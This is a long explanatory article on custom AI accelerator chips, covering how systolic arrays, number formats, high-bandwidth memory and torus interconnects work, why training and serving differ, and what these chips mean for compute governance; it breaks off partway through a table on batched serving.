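# Custom AI accelerator chips: what they are designed for, how their efficiency is judged, and why they are hard to build or obtain

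## What is a custom AI accelerator, and why does it matter for governing AI?

A custom AI accelerator is a neural-network chip that one large company designs, alone or with a specialist partner, mainly for its own data centres. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) was the first to become widely known. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have since designed their own. Nvidia and AMD instead design chips for sale to any buyer, which the industry calls merchant chips.

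Policymakers care about these chips because advanced AI needs a great deal of hardware, and hardware is easier to find, count and withhold than software. Compute governance is the attempt to oversee AI by tracking, allocating or restricting that hardware ("compute" is short for computing power). The best-known measure is the US export controls of October 2022, which banned selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI. Rules of that kind apply when a chip passes from one owner to another, but a custom accelerator can go from the factory to its owner's data centre without being offered on the open market.

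### The arithmetic inside a neural network

A neural network consists of many numbers, called weights, and instructions for combining them with an input. This is mostly done by matrix multiplication, in which two grids of numbers produce a third. Suppose one layer takes in two numbers for each word and outputs two. Its weights are 3 and 1 for the first output, and 2 and 4 for the second. One word is represented by the numbers 2 and 5, and another by 1 and 3.

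```
weights     words       outputs
[3  1]      [2  1]      [11   6]
[2  4]  ×   [5  3]  =   [24  14]
```

Each output comes from one row of weights and one column of inputs. The top left output is 3 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 11, and the bottom left is 2 × 2 + 4 × 5 = 24. The outputs for the second word are 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 6 and 2 × 1 + 4 × 3 = 14. This takes eight multiplications and four additions. Multiplying two square grids with n rows and n columns takes n³ multiplications and almost as many additions, or roughly 2n³ operations. At n = 4,096, that is about 137 billion. Each operation is simple, and no multiplication depends on the result of another, so a chip with thousands of multipliers can do thousands at once, provided the data arrive in time. Engineers call one such operation on decimal numbers a FLOP and measure a chip's speed in FLOP/s, the number it performs each second.

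Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* describes a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, as a sequence of these multiplications with simpler steps in between, such as rescaling numbers or adding two lists together.

A network does this arithmetic during both training and serving. During training, a developer's machines run examples through the network and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve its outputs. During serving, also called inference, the weights stay fixed and the network answers users. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) note in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that a training run takes far more computation than a single answer, but serving occupies most AI hardware because there are so many answers. They cite Google's estimate that serving used 60% of the company's machine-learning energy from 2019 to 2021, and Amazon's estimate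 that serving made up 90% of its cloud's machine-learning workload.

### General and specialised chips

The central processing unit (CPU) in every computer can run any program, and it is good at long chains of steps in which each depends on the last. Matrix multiplication rarely requires such chains. The graphics processing unit (GPU) began as a chip for drawing images, which, like matrix multiplication, repeats the same calculation on many numbers. Researchers started to train neural networks on GPUs around 2010 to 2012. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is more specialized than a GPU. Its designers decide in advance which tasks it will do well and leave out circuits that only other tasks need. A TPU, for example, does most of its arithmetic in a systolic array, a grid of multipliers and adders through which numbers flow in step.

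An accelerator takes two to three years to design, manufacture and install, and sceptics warned Google that AI would change so much in that time that its chips would be out of date on arrival. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the basic layout of the 2017 chip is still in use, even though the chips now run different kinds of networks. In 2016, multilayer perceptrons, an older and simpler kind of network, made up 61% of the work. Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, after the second TPU was already in service, and by 2026 transformers made up 74% of the load on Google's training TPUs.

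That is good evidence about one design, from the engineers who made it, and they add that the same isn't true of every accelerator. Microsoft's first attempt, the Maia 100, was less successful. According to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), Microsoft reportedly designed the chip more for image processing than for generative AI, and it never ran production AI services at scale.

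### How Google came to make chips

In 2013 Google hired Amir Salek to build a team to design chips for its data centres. Jonathan Ross, an engineer on the first TPU, has said that three groups at Google were working on AI accelerators and that the company chose the design with the systolic array. Norman Jouppi led the technical work, and the team took the chip from design to production in 15 months. The chip was modest by later standards, since it could run trained models but not train them, and it calculated with 8-bit whole numbers. Google began using it in its data centres in 2015, more than a year before announcing it.

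Google announced its chip in May 2016. Jouppi and colleagues recall that few people had expected a software company to make its own chips, and the chip's reported efficiency was also surprising. By Google's own measurements, it had 30 times the performance per watt of the GPUs of the day and 80 times that of CPUs when running trained models for users. These figures compare a specialised chip with general-purpose ones on the task it was designed for.

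Within four months Intel had spent billions of dollars on two startups that made neural-network hardware, and over 18 months venture capitalists put $1.5 billion into 45 more. Alibaba, Amazon and eventually Microsoft began developing their own chips. Jouppi and colleagues credit the TPU with inspiring all this. The timing fits, though demand for neural networks was rising anyway and would have drawn in some of that money without Google's example. By then Google was well into developing the second TPU, which could also train networks, and it put that chip into service in 2017.

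### The chips of December 2026

Five companies now have custom accelerators in use or close to it.

- Google: the eighth-generation TPU. Martin (2026), in *The 10 Hottest AI Chips Of 2026*, notes that it is the first generation to come in different versions for different work; the TPU 8t is for training and the 8i for serving.
- Amazon: Trainium3. Dotson (2026), in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*, reports that a version with an extra chip for faster answers, Trainium3SR, is in limited preview, and that Trainium4 will follow in 2027.
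- Microsoft: Maia 200, in service since January 2026.
- Meta: MTIA. As of May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, the MTIA 100 and 200 were in use, and Meta planned to deploy four more generations, the 300 to the 500, through 2027.
- OpenAI: Jalapeño, for serving only. OpenAI (2026) unveiled it in June and planned a first deployment by the end of the year.

These companies still buy Nvidia's chips as well as making their own. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, says it runs the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs and will add two million more over the next two years (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). Meta uses its own MTIA chips to serve models but trains its most advanced ones on Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at about 70% in May.

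### From drawing to data centre

OpenAI's Jalapeño chip shows how a custom accelerator is developed. OpenAI's engineers designed the architecture, which sets what calculating units the chip has, how much memory sits near them and how data moves between the two. Broadcom, the design partner, turned that architecture into something a factory could make. OpenAI says it took nine months to get from the first design to tape-out, when the finished design is sent for manufacture. Few firms do Broadcom's job, and Tom's Hardware estimates that Broadcom and its rival Marvell together hold roughly 95% of the market for co-designing custom AI chips.

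The design then goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by other firms. All five companies above use TSMC of Taiwan. In a step called advanced packaging, TSMC joins the processor closely to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which can supply data fast enough to keep the multipliers busy. Packaging capacity is scarce, and in May it limited output more than silicon manufacturing did.

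Packaged chips go onto boards and into racks. The electronics manufacturer Celestica does this work for Jalapeño. In the data centre, a dedicated network connects the chips into a pod, a group of accelerators that works as one machine. Every generation of Google's training TPU that Jouppi and colleagues describe has four chips per board, and a pod of Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, contains up to 9,216 chips. Someone who asks Microsoft 365 Copilot for a summary may be using a Maia 200 in Des Moines without knowing it.

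### The case for governing compute

Somebody could count or stop chips at each step on that path, and Sastry and colleagues built a general argument for governing compute on this. The paper's 19 authors include researchers from OpenAI, several universities and the Centre for the Governance of AI. They observe that AI development needs data, algorithms, compute and people who know how to use them. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and nearly impossible to recall once public, whereas a chip is a physical object that only one user can occupy at a time. They identify four properties that make compute governable.

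Large AI data centres are detectable because they require permits and a large power connection, and satellites can usually see them. Sastry and colleagues give the example of an Amazon cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A server with eight of these chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster's servers need more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling or storage. An owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, though in 2024 they knew of no AI supercomputer hidden that way. Training might also be spread over many smaller sites in the future. Satellite images can't show a regulator anything about the models inside a data centre, so the operator has to monitor its machines and report on them, which raises privacy questions.

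Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, most crudely by unplugging it. Hackers may get in, but the owner can remove them once it notices. With custom accelerators, the same company often designs the chips, owns them and rents them out, so a government that wants to keep someone from using a TPU depends largely on Google to do it.

Chips are quantifiable because they can be counted and have measurable speeds, memory sizes and network connections, but a rule based on these measures has to specify which operations it counts. An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, and that President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report the training of any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations. Owners had to report any cluster in one data centre that could exceed 10²⁰ operations per second. Jouppi and colleagues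 give the peak speed of a full Ironwood pod as 42.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s when each number occupies 8 bits, and 21.3 × 10¹⁸ when it occupies 16, which is slower but more precise. It would therefore take three pods to exceed the cluster threshold with 8-bit operations and five with 16-bit operations. A single pod running at peak speed would reach 10²⁶ operations in 27 days at 8 bits, or 54 days at 16.

The supply chain is also concentrated. In 2020 TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for chips made with the most advanced processes, and it depended on a single Dutch company, ASML, for the lithography machines that print the circuit patterns. Sastry and colleagues also put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre GPUs at more than 90%. Custom accelerators increase the number of chip designers but not the number of foundries, since the new designers all go to TSMC. A control on Nvidia's sales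 would therefore miss TPUs, while one on TSMC or ASML would still cover them. Sastry and colleagues warn that the supply chain could change.

The paper argues that these properties could help governments see more of what AI developers are doing, steer computing power towards beneficial uses and enforce rules against reckless ones. It also acknowledges weaknesses in this approach. The amount of compute behind a model is only a rough proxy for what the model can do, and better algorithms or chips change what any fixed threshold means. Some narrow models could be dangerous while needing little compute. Running one copy of a finished model takes so few chips that small deployments will mostly escape notice, especially when the weights are public. Controls also give their targets a reason to evade them or build a separate supply chain, and reporting can expose personal data and trade secrets.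 Licences for large amounts of compute might entrench the companies that already have it. For these reasons, the paper recommends excluding small-scale computing from any such regime. It also reports disagreement among its authors about which of the policies it describes would be desirable.

How far any of this applies to custom accelerators depends on how organisations get them. An organisation can build its own, as the five companies above have done, or obtain them from another company. Google has rented out TPUs through its cloud since 2018, and in October 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, committed to using up to a million of them. Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) report in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* that Amazon will sell Trainium3 to outside customers next year, which would make it partly a merchant chip. According to Roach (2026), in *OpenAI's custom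 Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use*, Jalapeño is for OpenAI's internal use, although the company has left open the possibility of a wider release.

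## How is a chip built for neural networks different inside?

Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium both multiply matrices in a systolic array, and much of the rest of each chip supplies that array with numbers. Researchers proposed systolic arrays in the 1970s. Jouppi recalls in *Architectures for the AI Era* (2025) that mainstream chip designers had largely forgotten them by the time Google began work on the first TPU in late 2013.

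### A multiplication, step by step

Each cell in a systolic array has one multiplier and one adder and connects only to its neighbours. The name comes from systole, the contraction of the heart, because at every tick of the chip's clock (a cycle) all the cells calculate at once and push their numbers one cell onward.

The example from the previous section, with weights of 3, 1, 2 and 4, fits a two-by-two grid of cells. The chip first loads one weight into each cell, where it stays. The numbers for each word then enter at the top and move down, while running totals move from left to right. A word's second number enters one cycle after its first, so that it arrives at the same time as the running total. *Cloud TPU* (Chao and Saeta, 2019) traces a three-by-three multiplication through Google's chip in the same way.

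| Cycle | Top left (weight 3) | Top right (weight 1) | Bottom left (weight 2) | Bottom right (weight 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 2 = 6 | idle | idle | idle |
| 2 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 6 + 1 × 5 = 11 | 2 × 2 = 4 | idle |
| 3 | idle | 3 + 1 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 4 + 4 × 5 = 24 |
| 4 | idle | idle | idle | 2 + 4 × 3 = 14 |

In cycle 1, the top left cell multiplies the first word's 2 by its weight of 3 and sends the result, 6, to the right. In cycle 2, the top right cell multiplies the same word's 5 by 1 and adds the 6 to produce 11, the first finished output. In the same cycle, the bottom left cell receives the 2 from above and multiplies it by a different weight. The second word follows one cycle behind the first. By the end of cycle 4, the right-hand cells have produced 11, 6, 24 and 14, the same four outputs as before.

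The four cells had time for 16 multiplications but did only eight, because some cells were waiting at the start and the end. Longer streams of inputs waste a smaller share of the time. For a grid N cells wide and a stream of M inputs, *SystolicAttention* (2025) gives the total time as M + 3N − 1 cycles, including loading the weights. A grid 128 cells wide is busy for only 25% of the time with 128 inputs, but for 96% with 8,192. The chip can also load the next set of weights while the last inputs are still passing through. Then only the first matrix multiplication in a series has to wait, according to *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of *How To Scale Your Model*.

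### Why reuse saves energy

The small grid read the number 2 from memory once and used it in two multiplications. A grid 128 cells wide would use it in 128. A CPU has no such grid, so for each multiplication it reads an instruction, fetches two numbers from its registers or on-chip memory, and puts the result back. Jouppi's slides show that these steps take more energy than the arithmetic does.

The energy figures that chip designers usually cite come from a 2014 talk by Mark Horowitz of Stanford and apply to an older generation of chips. Adding two 8-bit numbers takes 0.03 picojoules. Patel and Singh (2026) report in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that a typical on-chip decimal operation takes a few picojoules, while fetching 64 bits from memory outside the chip takes 1,300 to 2,600. Newer chips use less energy for both, but Patel and Singh find that the gap has not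 narrowed in proportion. Using the fetched data many times spreads out the energy of the fetch, so a 1,300-picojoule fetch used 128 times takes about 10 picojoules per use. Jouppi estimates that a 256×256 array uses each fetched number more than 100 times and cuts the energy overhead of each calculation by more than a factor of ten.

A bigger grid gives more reuse, but a matrix smaller than the grid leaves some cells idle. When Google's engineers designed TPU v2, they compared one 256×256 array with four of 128×128 and 16 of 64×64, all with the same peak speed. *Google's Training Chips Revealed* (Norrie, Patil and colleagues, 2020) reports that the four medium arrays spent 1.6 times as much of their time on useful work as the single large one. The 16 small arrays spent 1.7 times as much, but would have halved the reuse again. Google chose 128×128, then returned to 256×256 with its sixth-generation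 TPU, Trillium.

### From the grid to the peak speed

The size of the grid, the number of grids and the clock speed determine the peak speed a manufacturer advertises. TPU v2 has two grids. Its clock speed is 700 MHz, or 700 million cycles per second, according to Cutress (2020) in *Hot Chips 2020 Live Blog*. Each cell does one multiplication and one addition per cycle.

```
128 × 128 cells × 2 operations       = 32,768 operations per cycle
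32,768 × 2 arrays                    = 65,536 operations per cycle
65,536 × 700 million cycles a second = 45.9 trillion FLOP/s
```

Google rounds this to 46 TFLOP/s (one TFLOP/s is a trillion operations per second). TPU v3 has four arrays and runs at 940 MHz, so the same calculation gives 123 TFLOP/s, which matches Google's figure. The calculation assumes that every cell has work in every cycle, so the result is an upper limit, and most real programs run slower.

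### Fewer bits per number

A computer stores a decimal number in a form much like scientific notation. One bit holds the sign. Some bits hold the exponent, which sets how large or small the number can be, and the rest hold the fraction, which sets how precise it can be. FP32 and FP16 are standard formats, and Google devised BF16 for neural networks.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest number |
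|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | about 3 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 3 × 10³⁸ |

The number 90,000 is too large for FP16, but BF16 can store it as 90,112, the nearest value that seven fraction bits allow. Google's researchers found that neural networks tolerate this kind of rounding much better than they tolerate a narrow range. Training involves many tiny corrections to the weights, and FP16 rounds anything much below 6 × 10⁻⁸ to zero. Programmers who train in FP16 avoid this by scaling the values up and later scaling them back down. Chao and Saeta note that BF16 makes this unnecessary.

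BF16 began as a way to save storage. Jouppi explains that Google's software was cutting FP32 numbers to their first 16 bits before anyone built a circuit for the format. The short fraction also makes the multiplier smaller. A multiplier combines every bit of one fraction with every bit of the other, including each fraction's leading 1, which the format doesn't store, so BF16 needs 8 × 8 = 64 combinations, compared with 11 × 11 = 121 for FP16. TPUs add the products in FP32 because small rounding errors would otherwise accumulate over a long sum.

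Ironwood, from 2025, was the first TPU with circuits for FP8, and it runs twice as fast in FP8 as in BF16. One of the two usual versions of FP8 uses four bits for the exponent and three for the fraction, and the other uses five and two, so they too favour range. Eight bits leave little precision. In language models with more than about 6.7 billion weights, a few of the values passing between layers are around 100 times larger than the rest. Patel and Singh describe how simple conversion to 8-bit whole numbers sharply reduces accuracy in these models. Software can treat the large values separately, but this takes extra work.

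### Feeding the grid

TPU v1 used ordinary memory chips, which could not supply data to its array fast enough. Hot Chips' *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* lists their bandwidth as 34 gigabytes per second. For TPU v2, Google switched to high-bandwidth memory, which Jouppi and colleagues report supplies 700 gigabytes per second, about 20 times as much. At that rate, the memory supplies 350 billion BF16 numbers each second, while the chip's two arrays can do 23 trillion multiplications. Each number read from memory must therefore be used in about 66 multiplications to keep the arrays busy.

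A smaller and much faster memory on the chip itself sits between the HBM and the arrays. In a CPU this would be a cache, where the hardware automatically keeps copies of recently used data. A program has to wait for data that isn't in the cache, and its programmer can't easily predict when that will happen. A neural network does the same calculations in the same order each time it runs, so software can plan in advance which data to copy and when. On a TPU, the compiler, which translates a model into instructions for the chip, does this planning. Separate circuits copy the next block of numbers while the arrays work on the current one. How To Scale Your Model puts the speed of the on-chip memory at about 22 times that of HBM.

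This arrangement avoids the circuitry a cache needs and makes timing predictable. A single long instruction, 322 bits in TPU v2, directs the parts of a core together. The arrangement also moves complexity from the hardware to the compiler, and it works poorly for calculations whose next step depends on the data.

The simpler steps between matrix multiplications, such as replacing negative values with zero or turning scores into probabilities, need their own circuits. TPU v1 had a fixed circuit for a few of these steps. Norrie and colleagues describe how TPU v2's designers replaced it with a programmable vector unit, which applies one instruction to a list of numbers at once. The unit has 128 lanes, each handling eight numbers at a time.

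### Joining thousands of chips

According to Norrie and colleagues, a single TPU v2 would have needed 60 to 400 days to train one of Google's production models, so Google designed the chip from the start to work in large groups. In the simplest arrangement, every chip has a copy of the weights and works on different examples. After each step, the chips combine their corrections to the weights to keep the copies identical. They can't begin the next step until this exchange finishes, so a slow network would leave every array idle.

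TPUs have their own links to each other and a router on each chip, so messages between chips do not pass through a CPU or a separate network switch. Jouppi estimates that the links were 50 times faster and ten times cheaper than Ethernet, the usual data-centre network. In TPU v2, each chip has four links and connects to its nearest neighbours in a 16 × 16 grid. Cables also join the chips on each edge to those on the opposite edge, which turns the grid into a torus, the shape of a ring doughnut's surface. This reduces the greatest distance between any two chips from 30 hops, between opposite corners, to 16.

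From TPU v4 on, Google's training chips have six links each and form a three-dimensional torus. In a pod of 4,096 chips arranged as 16 × 16 × 16, the longest route between two chips is 24 hops, compared with 64 in a flat 64 × 64 torus. Nvidia's H100 GPUs can instead be connected through switches in groups of up to 256, so that any GPU can reach any other without going through a third, which suits irregular traffic. A torus is cheaper to wire and easier to enlarge, because the number of links per chip stays the same however many chips there are.

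A torus is vulnerable to failures because a broken machine leaves a hole in it. An Ironwood pod has 9,216 chips and 2,304 host computers, each feeding four chips. If each host worked 99.9% of the time and failed independently of the others, all of them would be working at once only about 10% of the time.

Since TPU v4, Google has dealt with this by building pods from cubes of 4 × 4 × 4 chips. Electrical cables join the 64 chips of a cube inside one rack. Each of the cube's six faces has 16 optical links, which run to optical circuit switches. Matching links on opposite faces share a switch, so a TPU v4 pod has 48 switches, and every cube connects to all of them. Inside a switch, tiny mirrors direct light from one fibre into another, and the operator can re-aim them within milliseconds. If a host fails, software turns the mirrors to replace the broken cube with a spare, which restores the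 torus. *Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google's software manages this on TPU v4.

An Ironwood pod has 144 cubes. Four 2,048-chip jobs together use 128 of them, leaving 16 as spares. The cubes in a job can be anywhere in the pod, whereas a job on TPU v2 and v3 needed a block of adjacent free chips. Google can also start using each cube as soon as its own chips and cables pass their tests, while a TPU v3 pod was unusable until all 1,024 chips were ready. In *TPU v4*, Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues (2023) put the optical parts at less than 5% of the system's cost and less than 3% of its power.

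The switches complicate any rule based on the size of a computing cluster. An operator can use software to run the same racks as one machine or as 144 separate ones, so an inspector who counts racks learns the size of the largest possible machine, not the one in use. Pods can also work together over ordinary networks. Google trained Gemini 2.5 this way, on several TPU v5p pods in more than one data centre. The American reporting rule of 2023 set its threshold per data centre, so it would have counted those sites separately.

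A slightly defective circuit can return a wrong number without stopping the machine or producing an error message, and the mistake can then degrade the model in training. Ironwood has a built-in test for its matrix units. Another circuit repeats a random sample of vector operations in otherwise idle moments and compares the results. Jouppi and colleagues say that this has found faulty chips in Google's data centres that every other check had missed.

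### From TPU v2 to Ironwood

The following figures from Jouppi and colleagues cover the five generations that Google built for training. Speeds are peak BF16 speeds.

| | TPU v2 (2017) | TPU v3 (2018) | TPU v4 (2021) | TPU v5p (2023) | Ironwood (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip (TFLOP/s) | 46 | 123 | 275 | 459 | 2,307 |
| On-chip vector memory (MiB) | 32 | 32 | 32 | 128 | 128 |
| HBM per chip (GiB) | 16 | 32 | 32 | 96 | 192 |
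| HBM bandwidth (GB/s) | 700 | 900 | 1,200 | 2,765 | 7,300 |
| Chips per pod | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 8,960 | 9,216 |
| Network | 2D torus | 2D torus | 3D torus | 3D torus | 3D torus |
| Speed per pod (10¹⁸ FLOP/s) | 0.01 | 0.13 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 21.3 |

Measured in BF16, the peak speed of a Google TPU pod grew about 1,800-fold in the eight years from TPU v2 to Ironwood, because each chip became 50 times as fast and a pod now holds 36 times as many chips. Google's headline figure of 3,600-fold compares Ironwood's 8-bit speed with TPU v2's 16-bit speed. Memory bandwidth per chip grew only about tenfold over the same period, so a program now has to reuse each number it loads from memory about five times as often to keep the arrays busy.

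### Trainium and the GPU

Amazon's Trainium2 has a similar design, which Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Difflet*, a paper on generating images and video with the chip. The chip has 96 GiB of HBM and eight cores, compared with two in a training TPU. Each core has a tensor engine (a 128×128 systolic array), an engine for operations on lists, and an engine for simple functions such as exponentials. A fourth, programmable engine handles other operations, and all four can run at the same time.

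As on a TPU, software decides what goes into the on-chip memory. Each core has one memory for working data and a smaller one for the tensor engine's results. The engines work in sequence during attention, the step in which a transformer calculates how relevant each token (a small piece of text or image) is to every other. The tensor engine first calculates relevance scores for 128 tokens at a time. The vector engine moves the scores into the working memory and blanks out any that should be ignored, and the scalar engine calculates their exponentials. Finally, the tensor engine multiplies the results by another matrix. The scores stay on the chip throughout, which saves the time and energy of moving them to HBM and back.

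Trainium2's software compiles programs for inputs of a fixed size, a restriction GPU programmers rarely face. If a request is shorter, the software pads it, or the developer compiles a second version. A 100-token input in a 128-token slot wastes 22% of the slot. Ma and colleagues arranged the padding so that one compiled program could serve prompts of every length.

GPUs have come closer to this design since 2017, when Nvidia began adding matrix units, which it calls Tensor Cores, to its data-centre GPUs. *A Computational Model for Tensor Core Units* (2019) treats these and the TPU's array as two versions of the same systolic method. In the TPU, one matrix stays in the cells while the other streams past, whereas in Nvidia's version both matrices move through the grid. Nvidia's grids are also much smaller, and each GPU has many of them.

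By 2026 the two kinds of chip had nearly the same speed, memory capacity and memory bandwidth. Patel and Singh give Nvidia's B200 a BF16 speed of about 2,250 TFLOP/s, with 192 gigabytes of HBM that deliver 8,000 gigabytes per second. Ironwood has 2,307 TFLOP/s, the same amount of memory and 7,300 gigabytes per second. Both support FP8. Jouppi and colleagues observe that most accelerators either started with systolic arrays and HBM or added them later.

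The remaining differences between GPUs and TPUs are of degree. A GPU has many small cores and hardware caches, and it switches to another group of calculations when one is waiting for data. A TPU has two large cores and relies on the compiler to prevent such waits. This makes the GPU more adaptable and the TPU simpler. A regulator trying to restrict powerful AI hardware would gain little from a legal distinction between "GPUs" and "AI accelerators", since a limit on speed and memory bandwidth would cover both the B200 GPU and the Ironwood TPU.

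### Do specialised chips go out of date?

Sceptics had warned Google that AI would change faster than anyone could build chips for it, and this nearly happened during the design of TPU v2. Early in 2015 researchers introduced batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network and could make training up to 14 times faster. It needed far more vector operations than the planned chip could do quickly, so Google's engineers made the vector unit eight times wider and added a circuit for inverse square roots. They could not have made these changes if the technique had appeared after they finished the design.

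The transformer appeared too late for TPU v2's designers to take it into account. Fifteen months after the paper's publication, transformers made up 21% of Google's production workload. Their share reached 60% in 2022 and 74% in 2026, while recurrent networks, previously the usual choice for language, fell below 0.5%. The chips still suited the new networks because these also spent most of their time multiplying matrices. TPU v2's designers had specialised the chip for an operation that many kinds of network share and left the rest to the programmable vector unit.

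TPUs contain small extra processors called SparseCores, designed to look up entries in the very large tables that recommendation systems use. Those systems made up 61% of the load on TPUs in 2016 but about a quarter in 2022. Google now also uses SparseCores to manage communication between chips.

However, the workload figures are weaker evidence than they look because they cover only the work that Google ran on its TPUs. Networks that ran badly on those chips could have been run on GPUs or never deployed, and so would be missing from the figures. Researchers also adapt their models to the hardware they have. The transformer displaced recurrent networks partly because it can process many words in parallel, which keeps large arrays busy. Patel and Singh interpret several later changes to attention as responses to limited memory bandwidth. The TPU's design may therefore have stayed stable partly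 because existing chips influence which ideas succeed. A new method that relied on irregular memory access and used few large multiplications would be a harder test of that design.

TPUs also fell behind in supporting FP8, which Nvidia's H100 offered in 2022, three years before Ironwood. The older TPUs still worked, but they could not use this more efficient arithmetic.

Adi Fuchs and David Wentzlaff raised a different objection in 2019, which they called the Accelerator Wall. Designers get a large gain when they first move a task from a general chip to a specialised one. After a generation or two they have removed most of the waste, and further gains come mainly from smaller transistors. Progress should then slow as transistors become harder to shrink. Jouppi and colleagues reply that TPUs have overcome this limit, citing the 3,600-fold growth in pod speed.

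That number does not answer the objection very well. A factor of 36 comes from using more chips and a factor of two from using shorter numbers. The remaining 50-fold gain per chip owes a good deal to packing transistors more densely, the source that Fuchs and Wentzlaff pointed to. Jouppi and colleagues attribute the larger arrays to improved logic density and stress that the underlying design hardly changed. If so, better specialisation can't explain most of the later gains. Their figures do show that a large company can keep making its AI systems much faster after the first specialised design, by improving the memory, packaging and networks as well as the transistors.

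Four Google employees wrote that paper, so they are judging their own employer's chips. HPCwire's *Google AI Supercomputer Shows the Potential of Optical Interconnects* (2023) also questions Google's comparisons between TPUs and GPUs, pointing out that Google usually tunes its applications for TPUs, so a test against Nvidia's A100 is not a like-for-like comparison.

Other companies' experience has been mixed. Microsoft's Maia 100 was a disappointment, and so was the British company Graphcore's processor, which had many small independent cores and a large amount of on-chip memory. Patel and Singh report that Graphcore struggled commercially and that another company bought it in 2024, but they do not say how far the architecture was to blame. Groq, whose founder had worked on the first TPU, also relied on on-chip memory. Each Groq chip holds only about 230 megabytes, so serving a model with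 70 billion weights takes around 576 chips, but together they produce text for each user roughly ten times as fast as an H100. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology, reportedly for about $20 billion, and hired its founder and core engineers.

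## Why do training and serving call for different chips?

Training and serving both consist mostly of matrix multiplication, but training reuses each weight far more. During training, a chip applies each weight it loads to thousands of tokens. When serving one user, it may load every weight in the model to produce a single token. Training speed therefore depends mainly on how fast the chip does arithmetic and exchanges data with other chips, while the speed of an answer depends mainly on how fast the chip reads from memory.

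### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A language model answers a request in two phases. In prefill, the chip processes all the tokens of the prompt together. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it.

Suppose a user sends a 4,096-token prompt to a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, and the model has 70 billion weights. Each token requires one multiplication and one addition per weight, so prefill requires about 2 × 70 billion × 4,096 operations, or 573 trillion. An Ironwood TPU could do that in a quarter of a second at its peak BF16 speed. Generating a 500-token answer requires about an eighth as many operations but would take almost ten seconds on the same chip.

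During both phases, the chip fills a store called the key-value cache. For each token, every layer of a transformer calculates a key, which the model uses to judge how relevant that token is to later ones, and a value, which holds the information the token contributes. Keys and values don't change during a request, so software saves them instead of recalculating them at every step. Patel and Singh give the size of the cache when each number has 16 bits:

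```
bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2
```

Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, each with eight key-value heads (parallel sets of keys and values), and 128 numbers per head. Each token therefore adds 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes to the cache. The first 2 counts keys and values separately, and the last is the number of bytes per number. The cache takes up 1.3 GB at 4,096 tokens and 42.9 GB at 131,072, compared with 140 GB for the weights.

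Older designs needed far more memory for the cache. By the same formula, GPT-3's cache would need 19.3 GB at 4,096 tokens. At 131,072 tokens, many more than GPT-3 could accept, it would need 618 GB, compared with 350 GB for the model's weights. Llama's designers shrank the cache by having groups of attention heads share keys and values. The Chinese developer DeepSeek instead compresses the keys and values together, which makes the cache about a tenth the size it would be in the original design.

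### The roofline formula

A chip can't calculate faster than its peak speed, or faster than its memory supplies data. The roofline formula combines these limits:

```
attainable FLOP/s = the lesser of   peak FLOP/s
                             and    memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity
```

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves from memory. Ironwood has a peak of 2,307 TFLOP/s in BF16 and a memory bandwidth of 7.3 terabytes per second, so it can perform about 316 operations in the time it takes to move one byte. A program with a lower arithmetic intensity leaves some of the chip's arithmetic units idle.

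Decoding one request has an intensity of about one operation per byte, far below 316, because each 16-bit weight occupies two bytes and is used in two operations. At that intensity, the formula gives 7.3 TFLOP/s, or 0.3% of Ironwood's peak. The chip must also read all 140 GB of weights for every token, so its memory bandwidth of 7,300 GB/s allows at most 52 tokens per second. In the example above, prefill uses each weight 4,096 times, so its intensity is well over 316.

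Doubling Ironwood's arithmetic speed would leave the limit at 52. Storing each weight in four bits would shrink the weights to 35 GB and raise the limit to about 209. Patel and Singh report that one method, GPTQ, compresses weights to three or four bits with little loss of accuracy. An operator can also divide the model among several chips, which combines their bandwidth, but the chips then spend time exchanging results.

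### Serving many users at once

Operators usually batch requests, decoding many together, so the chip reads the weights once per step for the whole batch. If Ironwood had to read only the weights, a batch of 316 requests would bring it to its peak speed. But it must also read each request's own cache at every step.

The table applies this to Llama 3 70B on one Ironwood chip. The chip's 192 GiB of memory is 206 GB in decimal units, which leaves 66 GB for caches after the model's weights are loaded. The table's figures are upper limits, since real systems also need memory for other data and lose time to delays.

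| Requests in the batch | Tokens in each cache | Data read per step | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 141 GB | 52 | 52 |
| 16 | 4,096 | 161 GB | 45 | 720 |
| 49 | 4,096 | 206 GB | 35 | 1,740 |
| 1 | 131,072 | 183 GB | 40 | 40 |

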